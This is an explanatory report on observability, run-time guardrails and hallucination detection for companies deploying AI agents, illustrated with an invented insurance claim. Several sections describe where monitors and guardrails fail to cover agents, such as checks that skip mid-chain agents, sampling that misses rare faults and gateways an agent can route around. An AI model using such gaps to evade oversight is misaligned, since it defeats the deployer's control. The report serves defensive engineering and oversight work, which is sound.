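# Observability, run-time guardrails and hallucination detection for companies that deploy AI: how the products work and how reliable they are

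## The proposal and the three products it names

Observability platforms, run-time guardrails and hallucination detectors are software products for organisations that use AI systems. These systems run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to a text prompt. An insurer may use one to answer customers, a hospital to summarise records, and a ministry to sort applications. The organisation that puts such a system into service (its deployer) often did not build the model and has little power to change it. The deployer can use these products to record what the system does, put checks around it, and score its answers for likely errors.

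In *AI Safety Needs Startups*, which BlueDot published in 2026, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes argue for selling these products. BlueDot is a non-profit that trains thousands of people a year in AI safety and biosecurity, and it runs "incubator weeks" for people who want to found companies. Mawby took part in the first one and is now building an AI safety company, and Landes is BlueDot's head of community and events. Both have a stake in the case they make, and they offer no test results for the products they recommend.

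Their suggestions cover four parts of the AI supply chain:

- Frontier models, meaning the most capable ones: interpretability tooling (software for examining a model's inner workings), infrastructure for evaluations, and environments for formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software meets a specification.
- Applications that startups build on those models: content screening, monitoring for misuse, and red-teaming as a service, in which hired testers attack a product to find its weaknesses.
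- Enterprise deployments: "Observability platforms, run-time guardrails, and hallucination detection."
- Market incentives: audit and certification of models, and insurance with terms that depend on safety.

For the enterprise item, Mawby and Landes set the standard that enterprises and governments that automate critical work with AI "should be able to catch issues early and reliably". They don't define either term. "Early" could mean before a false statement reaches a customer, before an action takes effect, or only before the same fault reaches the next thousand customers. A product can meet the last definition without meeting the other two. A check can also be unreliable in two ways, by missing faults or by raising false alarms.

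The list is based on a comparison with card payments. When a shopper taps a card, the shop's terminal sends the request to a payment processor, which forwards it to the card network. The issuing bank then authorises the payment, and clearing and settlement follow. Mawby and Landes argue that it would be a mistake to leave all fraud prevention to banks, even though a bank has to release the money, because fraud may be easier to catch at another link in the chain. A user's message to an AI application likewise passes through guardrails, model-selection software, observability layers and the model company's own safety measures. Any of these links could fail, and each is a possible place for a check. Mawby and Landes think this matters more as AI systems begin to browse, buy and run code by themselves.

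This is a good argument for looking beyond the model companies. It is not yet an argument that the checks work. A bank can compare a payment with hard records, such as the balance of the account or a list of stolen cards, whereas a check on an AI system's answer often has to work out what a paragraph of free text means and whether it is right. Nor do more links guarantee more protection: two checks that rely on the same out-of-date document will both pass the same mistake. (Whether a commercial route to safety is wise at all is a separate dispute.)

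### Answers from documents, and agents that act

A language model by itself can only produce text. It affects anything else through tools, as Weber explained in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (2026). The model emits a request, such as one to look up a record or send an email, and the surrounding software, which holds the passwords and the code, carries it out. A deployer can therefore put a check between the request and its effect.

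Many deployers want answers drawn from their own documents rather than from the model's training data, and they usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to get them. In the common form that Weber describes, software splits the documents into short passages in advance and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts each question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar vectors and inserts them into the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages. RAG reduces fabrication and lets a reader compare the answer with its sources, but the search can still fetch the wrong passage, or the model can misstate the right one. Because the model plays no part in the search in this form of RAG, these two errors have different causes and different fixes.

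"AI agent" has no settled meaning. Weber uses it for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while other writers reserve it for systems that use tools, plan or have some control over the order of steps. The narrower sense that matters most to a deployer is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call software tools that change things. In a common design, the model generates reasoning about the next step, calls a tool, processes the result and repeats the cycle until its output marks the task as complete.

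Mistakes are more serious in agents than in chat windows, where a wrong sentence has no consequences until a person acts on it. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that an agent may pass the same sentence to another tool, the system's memory or a second agent, which turns a local error into a failure of the whole system.

### One claim, three products

An invented example shows where each product would be used. An insurer uses an AI agent to handle household claims, and a customer reports a burst pipe. The agent fetches the customer's policy, which covers water damage up to $5,000. But it tells the customer the limit is $50,000 and prepares a payment on that basis.

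An observability platform keeps the record of all this and lets people search it, score it and set alerts on it. The idea is older than language models. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide to a widely used standard for collecting such data, defines observability as the ability to understand a system from the outside by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings. A trace is the record of one request from start to finish, and a span is one step within it. The insurer's trace would have one span for retrieving the policy, one for the model call that produced the message and one for the tool call that prepared the payment. A reviewer could see that the search had found the right document and that the error came later, but only if the insurer had stored the necessary data. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), platforms for language models capture traces, evaluation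 results, response times and usage, but they capture the actual inputs and outputs only "in some configurations". Without that text, the reviewer could see how long the agent took to answer, but not that it had added a zero.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) limits the term "run-time guardrail" to mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action during execution, which excludes audits after the fact. Koch's example is an agent that buys supplies for a company and needs a person's approval for any purchase above €5,000. He rates this rule highly suited to run-time enforcement because the amount is known before the order goes out and the rule needs no interpretation. He gives a low rating to the company's requirement that the ranking of suppliers stay fair and contestable, because there is no clear test of fairness that a guardrail could apply.

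The insurer's payment is easy to check because a guardrail could compare the amount with the limit in the policy database and hold any larger payment, without interpreting the conversation. The message to the customer is harder to check. The customer may already have a written promise of $50,000 in cover by the time the guardrail holds the payment, and only a check on the message's text could have prevented that.

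A hallucination detector supplies part of such a check. It takes an output and returns a score for how likely the output is to contain a false or unsupported statement, but it doesn't block or change the output. A guardrail can act on the score. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that many guardrails for language models let the model finish its response, score it, and then block or rewrite it. An observability platform can store the score for people to review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists hallucination detection among the metrics of one such platform, Arize Phoenix. If the insurer's detector gives the $50,000 message a high score and the score goes only to a dashboard, the customer still gets the message.

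Products on sale cross these boundaries. *Traccia* (2026) describes an observability platform that also enforces policy. It examines spans for signs of trouble and marks each violation for logging, a warning or a block. Because it examines spans after they finish, a block can prevent the next step but not the one that triggered it. If that step sent the money, the insurer gets less protection than the word "block" on the product page suggests. A buyer does better to ask what a product does and when than to rely on its category.

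### Unsupported and untrue

"Hallucination" is used both for false statements and for unsupported ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response". *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for fluent text that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. This broader definition includes unsupported statements that may well be true.

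Researchers therefore separate faithfulness from factuality. An output is faithful (some say "grounded") if the documents that the model received support it. It is factual if it is true of the world, whatever the documents say. The agent's $50,000 fails on both counts, which makes it an easy case. Two variations on the invented claim pull the criteria apart:

- Faithful but false. The customer paid last month to raise the limit to $10,000, but the document store still holds the old policy. The agent reports a limit of $5,000. Its source supports the answer, and the answer is wrong.
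- True but unsupported. The agent gives the correct limit and adds that water pipes can burst when they freeze. That is so, but the policy does not mention it.

Researchers working on automatic summaries have drawn this distinction before. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One system, summarising an article about a London mayoral election, added the year 2016, which was correct but not in the article. They called such additions factual hallucinations. But more than 90% of the unsupported additions were wrong, so with the systems of 2020, checking whether the article supported a claim was a fair substitute for checking whether it was true.

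It may be a worse one now, at least for short factual questions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two criteria down formally. In a simpler notation than theirs, give each claim $i$ in an answer three marks, each of them 0 or 1. Let $s_i = 1$ if a reference text gives enough evidence for the claim, $k_i = 1$ if the reference contradicts it, and $f_i = 1$ if it is a specific, checkable statement that is false. The answer counts as a hallucination when its score $H$ is 1:

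$$H_{\text{faith}} = \max_i \, (1 - s_i)$$

$$H_{\text{fact}} = \max_i \, \max(k_i, f_i)$$

An answer fails the first criterion if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. It fails the second only if it makes a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific, checkable claim that is false. A score of 1 means the answer fails. The remark about frozen pipes scores 1 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, and the out-of-date limit scores the reverse.

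Valjakka and colleagues then measured how much the choice matters. They had three small open models answer 300 questions each, and a person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. Then they gave the answers to model judges, which are language models instructed to grade another model's output. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B under a faithfulness-style instruction, it flagged 110 answers that the person had labelled correct. When it graded the same answers under an instruction that spelled out factual correctness, it flagged 20 correct answers.

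Claude Opus 4.7 was less sensitive. Its false alarms on the same answers fell from 27 to 17, apparently because it read the first instruction more generously. But true additions do seem to explain much of the effect. When the researchers cut the elaborations out of a set of answers, the share of sound answers flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The 110 flags are also false alarms only if the deployer is checking for truth. An insurer that wants its agent to state nothing beyond the policy might welcome many of them. An accuracy figure therefore means little until the deployer has decided which fault it is looking for.

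### Hits, misses and false alarms

The same experiment serves to define the usual measures. The person had judged 134 of the 300 Llama answers faulty and 166 sound. Recall is the share of faulty outputs that a check flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact faulty. The false positive rate is the share of sound outputs that the check flags by mistake. The published counts give these figures for GPT-5.4:

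| Instruction to the judge | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 133 of 134 | 110 of 166 | 99% | 55% | 66% |
| Factual correctness | 121 of 134 | 20 of 166 | 90% | 86% | 12% |

The first row shows how recall alone can mislead. A vendor could truthfully report that the judge caught 99% of hallucinations, even though it also flagged two-thirds of the good answers. Precision depends on how common faults are, and few deployers would keep a system that got 45% of its answers wrong.

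Most detectors return a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an output is flagged. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. According to *Classification*, Google's lesson for software developers, the AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random faulty output above a random sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

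A detector with a good AUROC can still require a choice between missing more errors and raising more false alarms. One of Google's illustrations shows a curve with an AUROC of 0.84. One threshold on that curve gives a recall of about 75% and a false positive rate of about 25%. Another raises recall to about 95% and the false positive rate to about 40%. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For the insurer, a missed payment error could cost $45,000, while a false alarm could take a few minutes of a clerk's time, so a low threshold makes sense for payments. A higher threshold may be better for routine chat messages, where every false alarm keeps a customer waiting.

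A running product does not produce any of these measures automatically. A guardrail's log gives the share of outputs it blocked, which a buyer could easily mistake for a measure of quality. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail system for agents, warns that rates of allowing and blocking are not estimates of error, and that estimating error requires examples with known labels or a sample that independent reviewers have judged. For the insurer, that means paying people to read some of the messages its guardrail let through.

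## How observability platforms record and review an AI system's work

The insurer can review only the messages it kept. Its ordinary monitoring software is little help, because it records whether each program is running, how fast it responds and how often it returns an error. Imoh (2026) explains in *What Is AI Observability?* that dashboards may show healthy services while the AI system's answers are wrong, because every request completed. The insurer's agent promised $50,000 within seconds, and the web server sent the reply with status code 200, which means success.

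A fault can also appear many steps after its cause. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), an agent reads an outdated record at step 3 and the failure appears at step 18. A reviewer who has only the last step can't trace the failure to that record. In January 2026, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* reported that few organisations had reliable ways to assess the quality of live outputs, beyond error rates and response times.

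### From code to trace

Recording starts with instrumentation, code that developers put around each step to note what happened. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives a wrapper for a single model call. It opens a span, which is a timed record of the call, notes the provider and the model's name, and sends the request. When the reply arrives, it adds the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text. Then it closes the span, which records the duration. Small mistakes in placement distort the record. If the wrapper leaves out automatic retries, a refused request followed by a successful one looks like a single fast call.

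Ready-made instrumentation covers many common libraries, but engineers have to build and maintain it. Each new framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), and the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work. Model companies have also begun to supply traces. In October 2026, Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform as a public beta (Smith, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, 2026).

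Tool calls are often missing from the record because the deployer's own code often runs the tools. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* encourages developers to instrument by hand any tool call that automatic instrumentation doesn't cover. Automatic instrumentation could easily miss the insurer's payment tool, which is the step the insurer would most want on record.

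Each span has a start time, an end time and a link to its parent, the step that started it. The platform uses the links to arrange a trace's spans into a tree. A typical run recorded for *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) had between tens and a few hundred spans, and one representative run had 64.

When a task passes between several agents, each agent also has to send the trace's identifier with its message so that the next agent's spans join the same tree. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that does this. Without the identifier, the record of the task is split into separate pieces. The system in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) has five instrumented components that each write a separate log, so a reviewer who wants to follow one request has to join the logs afterwards.

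Many deployers also run a collector, a program that sits between the application and the platform. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes a collector that receives the spans, standardizes their field names, removes sensitive content and sends the rest to the platform.

### What a span holds

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are a list of agreed names for the fields of a span, so that one company's platform can read what another company's software recorded. The main fields are these:

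| Step | Standard fields | Fields the deployer has to switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that replied, settings, tokens in and out, reason for stopping | Instructions, messages sent to the model, the model's reply, list of available tools |
| Document search | Data source, number of results requested | Search text, identifiers and relevance scores of the documents found |
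| Tool call | Tool's name, type and description, identifier of the call | Arguments and result |

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are not finished. In May 2026 they still had the status "Development", with no public date for a stable version, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026). They moved to their own repository in June and had no official release by 21 August, Wang (2026) noted in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, published by another vendor. On 4 December, Holloran found that everything in the repository was still in Development.

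Field names can change. The conventions on OpenTelemetry's main site use `cache_creation.input_tokens`, for example, while Holloran's December code uses `cache_write.input_tokens` for the same quantity. Fngi (2026) warns in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, a Chinese-language guide, that a dashboard that filters on an old name can lose part of its data without showing an error. Even when the name is agreed, providers may count different things. OpenAI's count of prompt tokens includes text that the provider had cached from earlier requests, and Anthropic's count of input tokens leaves it out. Holloran points out that if a developer copies both numbers straight into one chart, a heavily cached Anthropic call looks almost free beside an identical OpenAI call.

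### The insurer's claim as a trace

Here is the invented claim as a short trace, with invented timings:

| Span | Time | Status | Default record | Record with content switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 6.1 s | OK | Agent's name | Customer's report of a burst pipe |
| Document search | 0.3 s | OK | Name of the policy store | Identifier of the customer's policy |
| Model call | 4.9 s | OK | Model, 2,140 tokens in, 96 out | In: policy passage with a $5,000 limit. Out: message promising $50,000, and a request to pay it |
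| Payment tool | 0.4 s | OK | Tool's name | Amount: $50,000. Result: payment prepared |

The fault is visible in the model call, where the input contains $5,000 and the output contains $50,000. The payment span shows only the resulting amount, with nothing to mark it as wrong. If the search had instead fetched a neighbour's policy with a $50,000 limit, the model's input and output would match, and the fault would be in the search span. This is how a trace separates the two kinds of RAG error. This example took only four spans; controlled tests can measure how well people and programs find faults in traces of realistic length.

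The default column is no use for any of this. It shows four steps that succeeded.

### Why the text is off by default

The vendor OpenObserve points out that engineers usually have to read the prompt and the reply to debug a bad answer, whereas they can usually fix a slow database query without reading customers' data. For the insurer, that text includes names, addresses and accounts of damage to people's homes. OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for not recording it unless the deployer opts in: storage costs, legal requirements, and the need to give engineers different access from the people who handle customer data.

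Once a deployer opts in, its log holds a second copy of sensitive records. Anthropic lets companies send telemetry from its Claude add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook to their own collector. The spans in this telemetry include prompt text, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses. Holloran says a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

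There are ways to reduce the risk, and each has a price:

- Separate storage. The deployer keeps the text in a store with its own access controls and puts only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, although its conventions still list a common format for the references as work to do. The sensitive text still exists, so someone still has to protect it.
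- Redaction. A collector can remove sensitive content before the spans leave the company. But a rule that masked every sum of money would also delete the evidence of the insurer's fault.
- Fingerprints. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* can store a short preview of a prompt and a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the full text. A reviewer can use the hash to confirm that two prompts were identical, but can't recover the $5,000 limit from it.

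### Scoring the traces

A busy deployer has far more traces than its staff can read, so platforms score them automatically. Langfuse, one such platform, offers two kinds of automatic scorer, described in its guide *Evaluate Production Traffic*. A code check is a small program that tests something definite, such as whether a required field is present or a keyword appears. The insurer could write one that compares each payment with the policy limit. Model judges score qualities that depend on the meaning of the text, such as relevance or tone. They need careful instructions, as the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues showed, and every judgement costs money.

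In Langfuse, the user tries a scorer on real traces until its results look right, then adds a rule for which new traces the scorer will score. Before the rule takes effect, the user can see how many traces matched it in the past week and, if the scorer is a model judge, the estimated cost. If the cost is too high, the guide recommends scoring a smaller share.

Users also supply feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback is easy to collect, but it can miss errors that please the user. A customer who has just been wrongly told that the insurer will pay $50,000 has no reason to press thumbs-down. Human reviewers can catch such errors, but reviewing takes time. OpenTelemetry's conventions include fields for a score and a label such as "pass" or "fail", so different tools can share results, but these fields don't show whether the scorer was reliable.

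### What a sample misses

Because judges and reviewers are expensive, many deployers score only a sample. Splunk's platform stores every trace but scores only the percentage the deployer sets. Grafana's documentation uses 10% as its example. Datadog's *Automation Rules* recommends starting at 1–2% for queues that people read and caps the rate at 5%. A queue stops taking new traces once it holds 1,000.

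Small samples are poor at finding rare faults. If a fault occurs in $n$ traces a month and the platform scores a random share $s$ of all traces, then

$$\text{expected faulty traces scored} = ns$$

$$\text{chance of scoring at least one} = 1 - (1 - s)^n$$

Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 requests a month and the $50,000 error occurs in 20 of them:

| Share scored | Traces scored per month | Faulty traces expected among them | Chance of at least one |
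|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1 | 64% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2 | 88% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 20 | 100% |

If the insurer scores 1% of traces, it can expect to score one such trace every five months. By then about 100 customers will have had the wrong answer. The scorer may also miss the fault. With a recall of 90%, the expected number of detections falls from 0.2 a month to 0.18.

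Reviewers can still find unscored traces in storage after a complaint. Some deployers also save money by discarding some traces entirely, so reviewers can't go back to them. The software often decides whether to keep a trace when its first span opens, using details such as the provider and the model's name. The AI system hasn't produced its answer by then, so the decision can't depend on whether the answer is wrong.

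Targeted sampling partly solves the problem. Splunk suggests scoring every trace from a newly signed customer, and the insurer could do the same for every trace that contains a payment. LangChain's LangSmith platform can send all traces with negative feedback to human reviewers. But a targeted sample does not give the error rate of the whole system, so a deployer that wants that rate also needs a random sample.

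The platforms' designs also limit what a rule can catch, and when. Datadog's routing rules examine each span as it arrives and cannot combine several, so a rule could not compare the amount in the payment span with the limit in the model call. For conditions on whole traces, Datadog directs users to a separate monitoring feature. LangSmith can apply a rule to an entire conversation, but only after the conversation has been idle for a set time (10 minutes by default and at least two), and by then the customer has read the promise.

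### Drift, alerts and regression tests

Platforms also chart scores over time. A falling average is a sign of drift, a change in what users ask or how the system answers, and it may follow a new model version or a reworded prompt. The deployer can set an alert on the chart. LangChain's *Alerts in LangSmith* suggests watching for slower responses, unexpected costs, changes in feedback scores and requests that a model provider refuses because it has received too many. Langfuse added alerts tied to individual scorers in September 2026 (Wochinger, 2026, *Create alerts for evaluators*).

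An alert on an average will catch common faults but miss rare ones. Suppose 95% of the insurer's answers normally pass. If a bad prompt change spoils one good answer in ten, the pass rate falls to about 85%, and a 10% sample, or about 330 scores a day, is enough to reveal the drop within a day. Twenty new $50,000 promises a month would lower the rate only from 95% to 94.98%, which no usable threshold would detect. For rare and costly faults, the insurer therefore needs alerts on individual events, such as any payment above the policy limit.

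Alerts also depend on the order in which rules run. LangSmith runs each rule on its own schedule, so a rule that forwards traces to another system may run before the scorer has finished. The deployer has to add a filter that makes the forwarding rule wait for the scorer.

Once someone has confirmed a failure, developers can turn it into a regression test. They save the input with the correct answer and run each new version of the system on it before release. Langfuse's *Evaluation Overview* describes this loop from trace to dataset to pre-release check. Datadog's security team works in a similar way on AI Guard, a product that blocks unsafe behaviour by AI agents. Its engineers use traces to see each decision the system made, and run experiments on datasets to measure the effect of changing a model, prompt or rule.

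The loop is only partly automatic. A LangSmith rule can copy a trace's input and output into a dataset, but if the trace failed, the output is wrong and a person has to supply the right answer. Models can also give different answers to the same request, so developers have to run each test several times. Even then, the test guards against a repeat of a fault that has already reached a customer.

### What a trace cannot show

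A complete trace still doesn't show why the model wrote $50,000. The spans record inputs and outputs but, as Wang notes, not the model's private reasoning. Developers can test a guess, for instance by rewording the prompt and rerunning the request many times, but the evidence then comes from the experiment, not the trace.

A trace also lacks facts that never entered the system. In the earlier case of the out-of-date policy, the trace would show no error, because the passage and the answer both give $5,000. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System*, OpenTelemetry's spans don't capture how up to date an agent's stored records are. The insurer could add a field for the policy's date, which would at least give a reviewer a reason to check.

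If developers don't instrument a step, it leaves no span, and the trace looks the same as if the step had never happened. If the insurer's developers later gave the agent an email tool and forgot to instrument it, the trace would end with the payment even if the agent then emailed the customer, and a reviewer would conclude that the customer had received no email.

The conventions also don't cover who authorised an agent to act and within what limits, which an auditor would want to know, as TinyFish points out. The fields for an agent's name, identifier and version are enough only for a developer who wants to know which software ran. If a clerk at the insurer approved the $50,000 payment, the insurer has to record the approval itself.

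## How run-time guardrails stop or change an AI system's output and actions

Anyone who reads the insurer's trace can see the $50,000 error, but by then the customer has usually read the message. A run-time guardrail has to find the error while the request is in progress, when software can still hold back the message or the payment. What the guardrail can do depends on where in the request it runs and what kind of check it is.

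### Five places for a check

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a guide to the company's NeMo Guardrails library, lists checks on user input, retrieved documents, the course of a conversation, tool calls and their results, and the model's output. Input and output checks are the most common. For the insurer's claim, the main places would be these:

| Point in the request | What the check can examine | What it could do |
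|---|---|---|
| Input, before the model runs | The customer's message | Mask a bank account number, or turn away a request that has nothing to do with insurance |
| Retrieved documents | The passages found and their labels | Drop a neighbour's policy and search again |
| Output | The finished message, and the policy passage if developers supply it | Block the promise of $50,000, or have the model rewrite it |
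| Tool call, before it runs | The tool's name and arguments | Refuse the payment, or hold it for a clerk |
| Tool result, before the model reads it | Whatever the tool returned | Remove another customer's details, or stop the task if the payment system recorded the wrong amount |

At any of these points, the check can also let the request pass and log a warning. An input check cannot catch the insurer's error, because the model hasn't made it yet. A check on a tool result comes too late to prevent the action, but it can stop the agent from building on a bad result.

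A guardrail can block a tool call without ending the task. According to *Guardrails*, a page in the documentation for OpenAI's agent-building toolkit, a tool check can let the call run, skip it and send the model a message, or stop everything with an error. The message lets the agent correct the call. Riley (2026) reported similar choices in a product from the security startup Arcjet, in *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production*. The application can halt the call, ask a person or send the agent an explanation, and a second check examines the result.

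Checks can miss whole parts of a system. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the insurer's chat agent passed claims to a payments agent in the middle of the chain, neither check would cover the payments agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect. The toolkit's tool checks cover functions that developers define, but not some built-in tools, such as the one that runs commands on a computer.

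Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a check that runs outside the agent's code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a design in which a gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call that no rule permits. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would never let it use. It can't block a call to a payment system if the agent can reach that system by another route.

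### The payment limit as a rule

A deterministic rule gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same. The simplest kind is a schema, a list of the fields a tool call must contain and the type of each. A schema could reject a payment of "fifty thousand" because the amount must be a number, but it would accept 50000. Permissions determine who may use which tool. Limits compare values, and the insurer's might look like this:

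```
before prepare_payment(claim_id, amount):
    limit = policy_database.limit_for(claim_id)
    if limit is missing:   hold for a clerk
    if amount > limit:     hold for a clerk
    otherwise:             allow
```

If every payment passes through this code, no single payment above the recorded limit for that claim number can go ahead without a clerk. It doesn't matter how the model arrived at $50,000. But the rule does nothing about these errors:

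- The agent promises the customer $50,000 in writing.
- The repair cost $450 and the agent pays $4,500, which is under the limit.
- The agent wrongly rejects the claim, so there is no payment to check.
- The agent enters the claim number of a neighbour whose limit is $50,000.
- The agent makes ten payments of $5,000.

The rule can also hold a valid payment. If the customer has raised the limit to $10,000 but the database still has the old figure, a payment of $8,000 will wait for a clerk.

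The neighbour's claim number gets through because the model supplied the value that the rule uses to find the limit. AWS distinguishes such values from facts that come from a source the model cannot alter, such as the customer's login token. The insurer could use the login to find the customer's own policies and reject claim numbers from any other policy.

To stop the ten payments, the rule must keep track of earlier calls. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes other errors that pass a check on single calls, such as when an agent looks up one account number and sends money to another that it made up, or approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language for rules about sequences of calls. A Dogwood rule can require an earlier approval, count actions or keep a running total.

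Rules that cap an agent's total spending are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of an agent with a $5,000 cap that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. Adding up requests instead would block the third. The count also restarts with each new session, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, and a rule can look back at most 24 hours. An insurance claim can stay open for weeks, so an insurer would do better to total all payments on the claim, including pending ones, in its own database.

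### Mistakes in the rules

A computer enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* introduces Cedar, the language on which Dogwood builds, with a rule that is supposed to allow refunds of "$500 or less". The code only allows refunds of less than $500, so it would refuse one of exactly $500. OpenAI's *Guardrails* page contains a more serious error. Its first sample check is meant to stop people from getting help with maths homework, but it trips when the model finds that a message is *not* homework, so it would block other messages and let homework requests through.

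Software can find some of these mistakes. AWS's analysis tool converts Cedar rules into formulas and looks for contradictions, such as a refund rule that requires a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once. It can also compare two versions of a rule and report whether the new one allows more. But "less than $500" is a consistent rule, so only someone who knows what the company intended can tell that it is wrong. The analysis also doesn't work on Dogwood's conditions about past events.

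AWS and others now let customers write rules in plain English and have a language model convert them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this approach by having a small open model convert an airline's and a retailer's customer-service policies into rules, five times each, and comparing every candidate rule with the list of available tools. The comparison found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline candidates and 7 of 53 retail ones. One retail candidate blocked every tool, including the two that performed authentication, until the customer had been authenticated. Some airline candidates required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look something up. A much larger model did better but still produced a rule that would have refused every call in the airline system.

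Yu and colleagues' program repaired or rejected these candidates automatically, but it couldn't detect a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. For example, a telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model wrote a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the error by replaying old conversations through the rules. In conversations that had ended successfully, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

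The insurer could run the same test on its stored traces if it had kept the tool arguments. AWS also lets customers run a new temporal rule in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them.

### Checks that interpret text

Guardrails use trained classifiers and model judges for questions that can't be answered by comparing two numbers, such as whether a message is abusive or whether a customer agreed to a settlement.

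A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign text to categories. Many classifiers return a risk score, and the guardrail acts when the score reaches the deployer's threshold. The insurer might block messages that score above 0.9 and send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a person. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025) describes filters that scan text sentence by sentence and replace offending passages with a notice. Fixed rules can also use the score. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes policies that combine a classifier's score with limits on a tool call and the session's history.

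Other classifiers give a plain verdict. The internet company Cloudflare runs prompts and replies through Meta's Llama Guard classifier and lets customers ignore, flag or block each category of hazard. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao shows Cloudflare blocking a question about stealing company data because it falls under "Non-Violent Crimes".

The $50,000 message would pass a classifier because it is polite, lawful and free of private data, and classifiers detect only the kinds of fault that their training labels covered. Many classifiers exist mainly to stop people who deliberately try to get past guardrails. Success against these attackers is no evidence that a classifier can detect an honest mistake about a policy limit.

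A model judge checks whether a proposed step complies with the company's written policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a judge that reads the policy and the conversation before each tool call that would change data, so it can check whether the customer agreed to the payment. The insurer's pseudocode cannot check this because it receives only a claim number and an amount.

Asking a judge for one overall verdict leaves a lot to its interpretation. The system in *Think Before You Act* (2026) breaks the policy into questions that each test a single fact. For instance, before an agent cancels a booking, a separate reviewer checks whether the agent listed the details and whether the user explicitly confirmed. Developers can then see which answer led to a block.

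A judge that runs only before the final action might still not detect a skipped step until late in the conversation. If the insurer's agent did not ask for photographs of the damage, the customer might learn this only when the payment was due. *PolicyGuide* (2026) proposes converting the policy into a map of the workflow and checking the agent's position on it at each turn. This also covers tasks such as telephone troubleshooting, where the agent may never make a tool call that changes data.

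Judges also take time, because each check needs another model call. Yu and colleagues' rebuilt version of PolicyGuard's judge made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average, while their compiled rules took microseconds. This is a good reason to use a judge only for checks that rules can't do.

A guardrail that combines code with a language model can still fail if the model gives the code wrong inputs. In *VeriGuard* (2025), software proves that the policy code meets its specification, but a language model fills in the code's inputs at run time. If that model recorded an insurer's $5,000 limit as $50,000, the code would enforce the wrong limit.

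### From written policy to logic

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks apply formal logic to the text of an answer. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and a language model extracts variables and rules from it. Suppose that every policy the insurer sells has a $5,000 limit for water damage. In the notation that AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses, the rule would be:

```
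(=> (= damageType WATER) (= coverLimit 5000))
```

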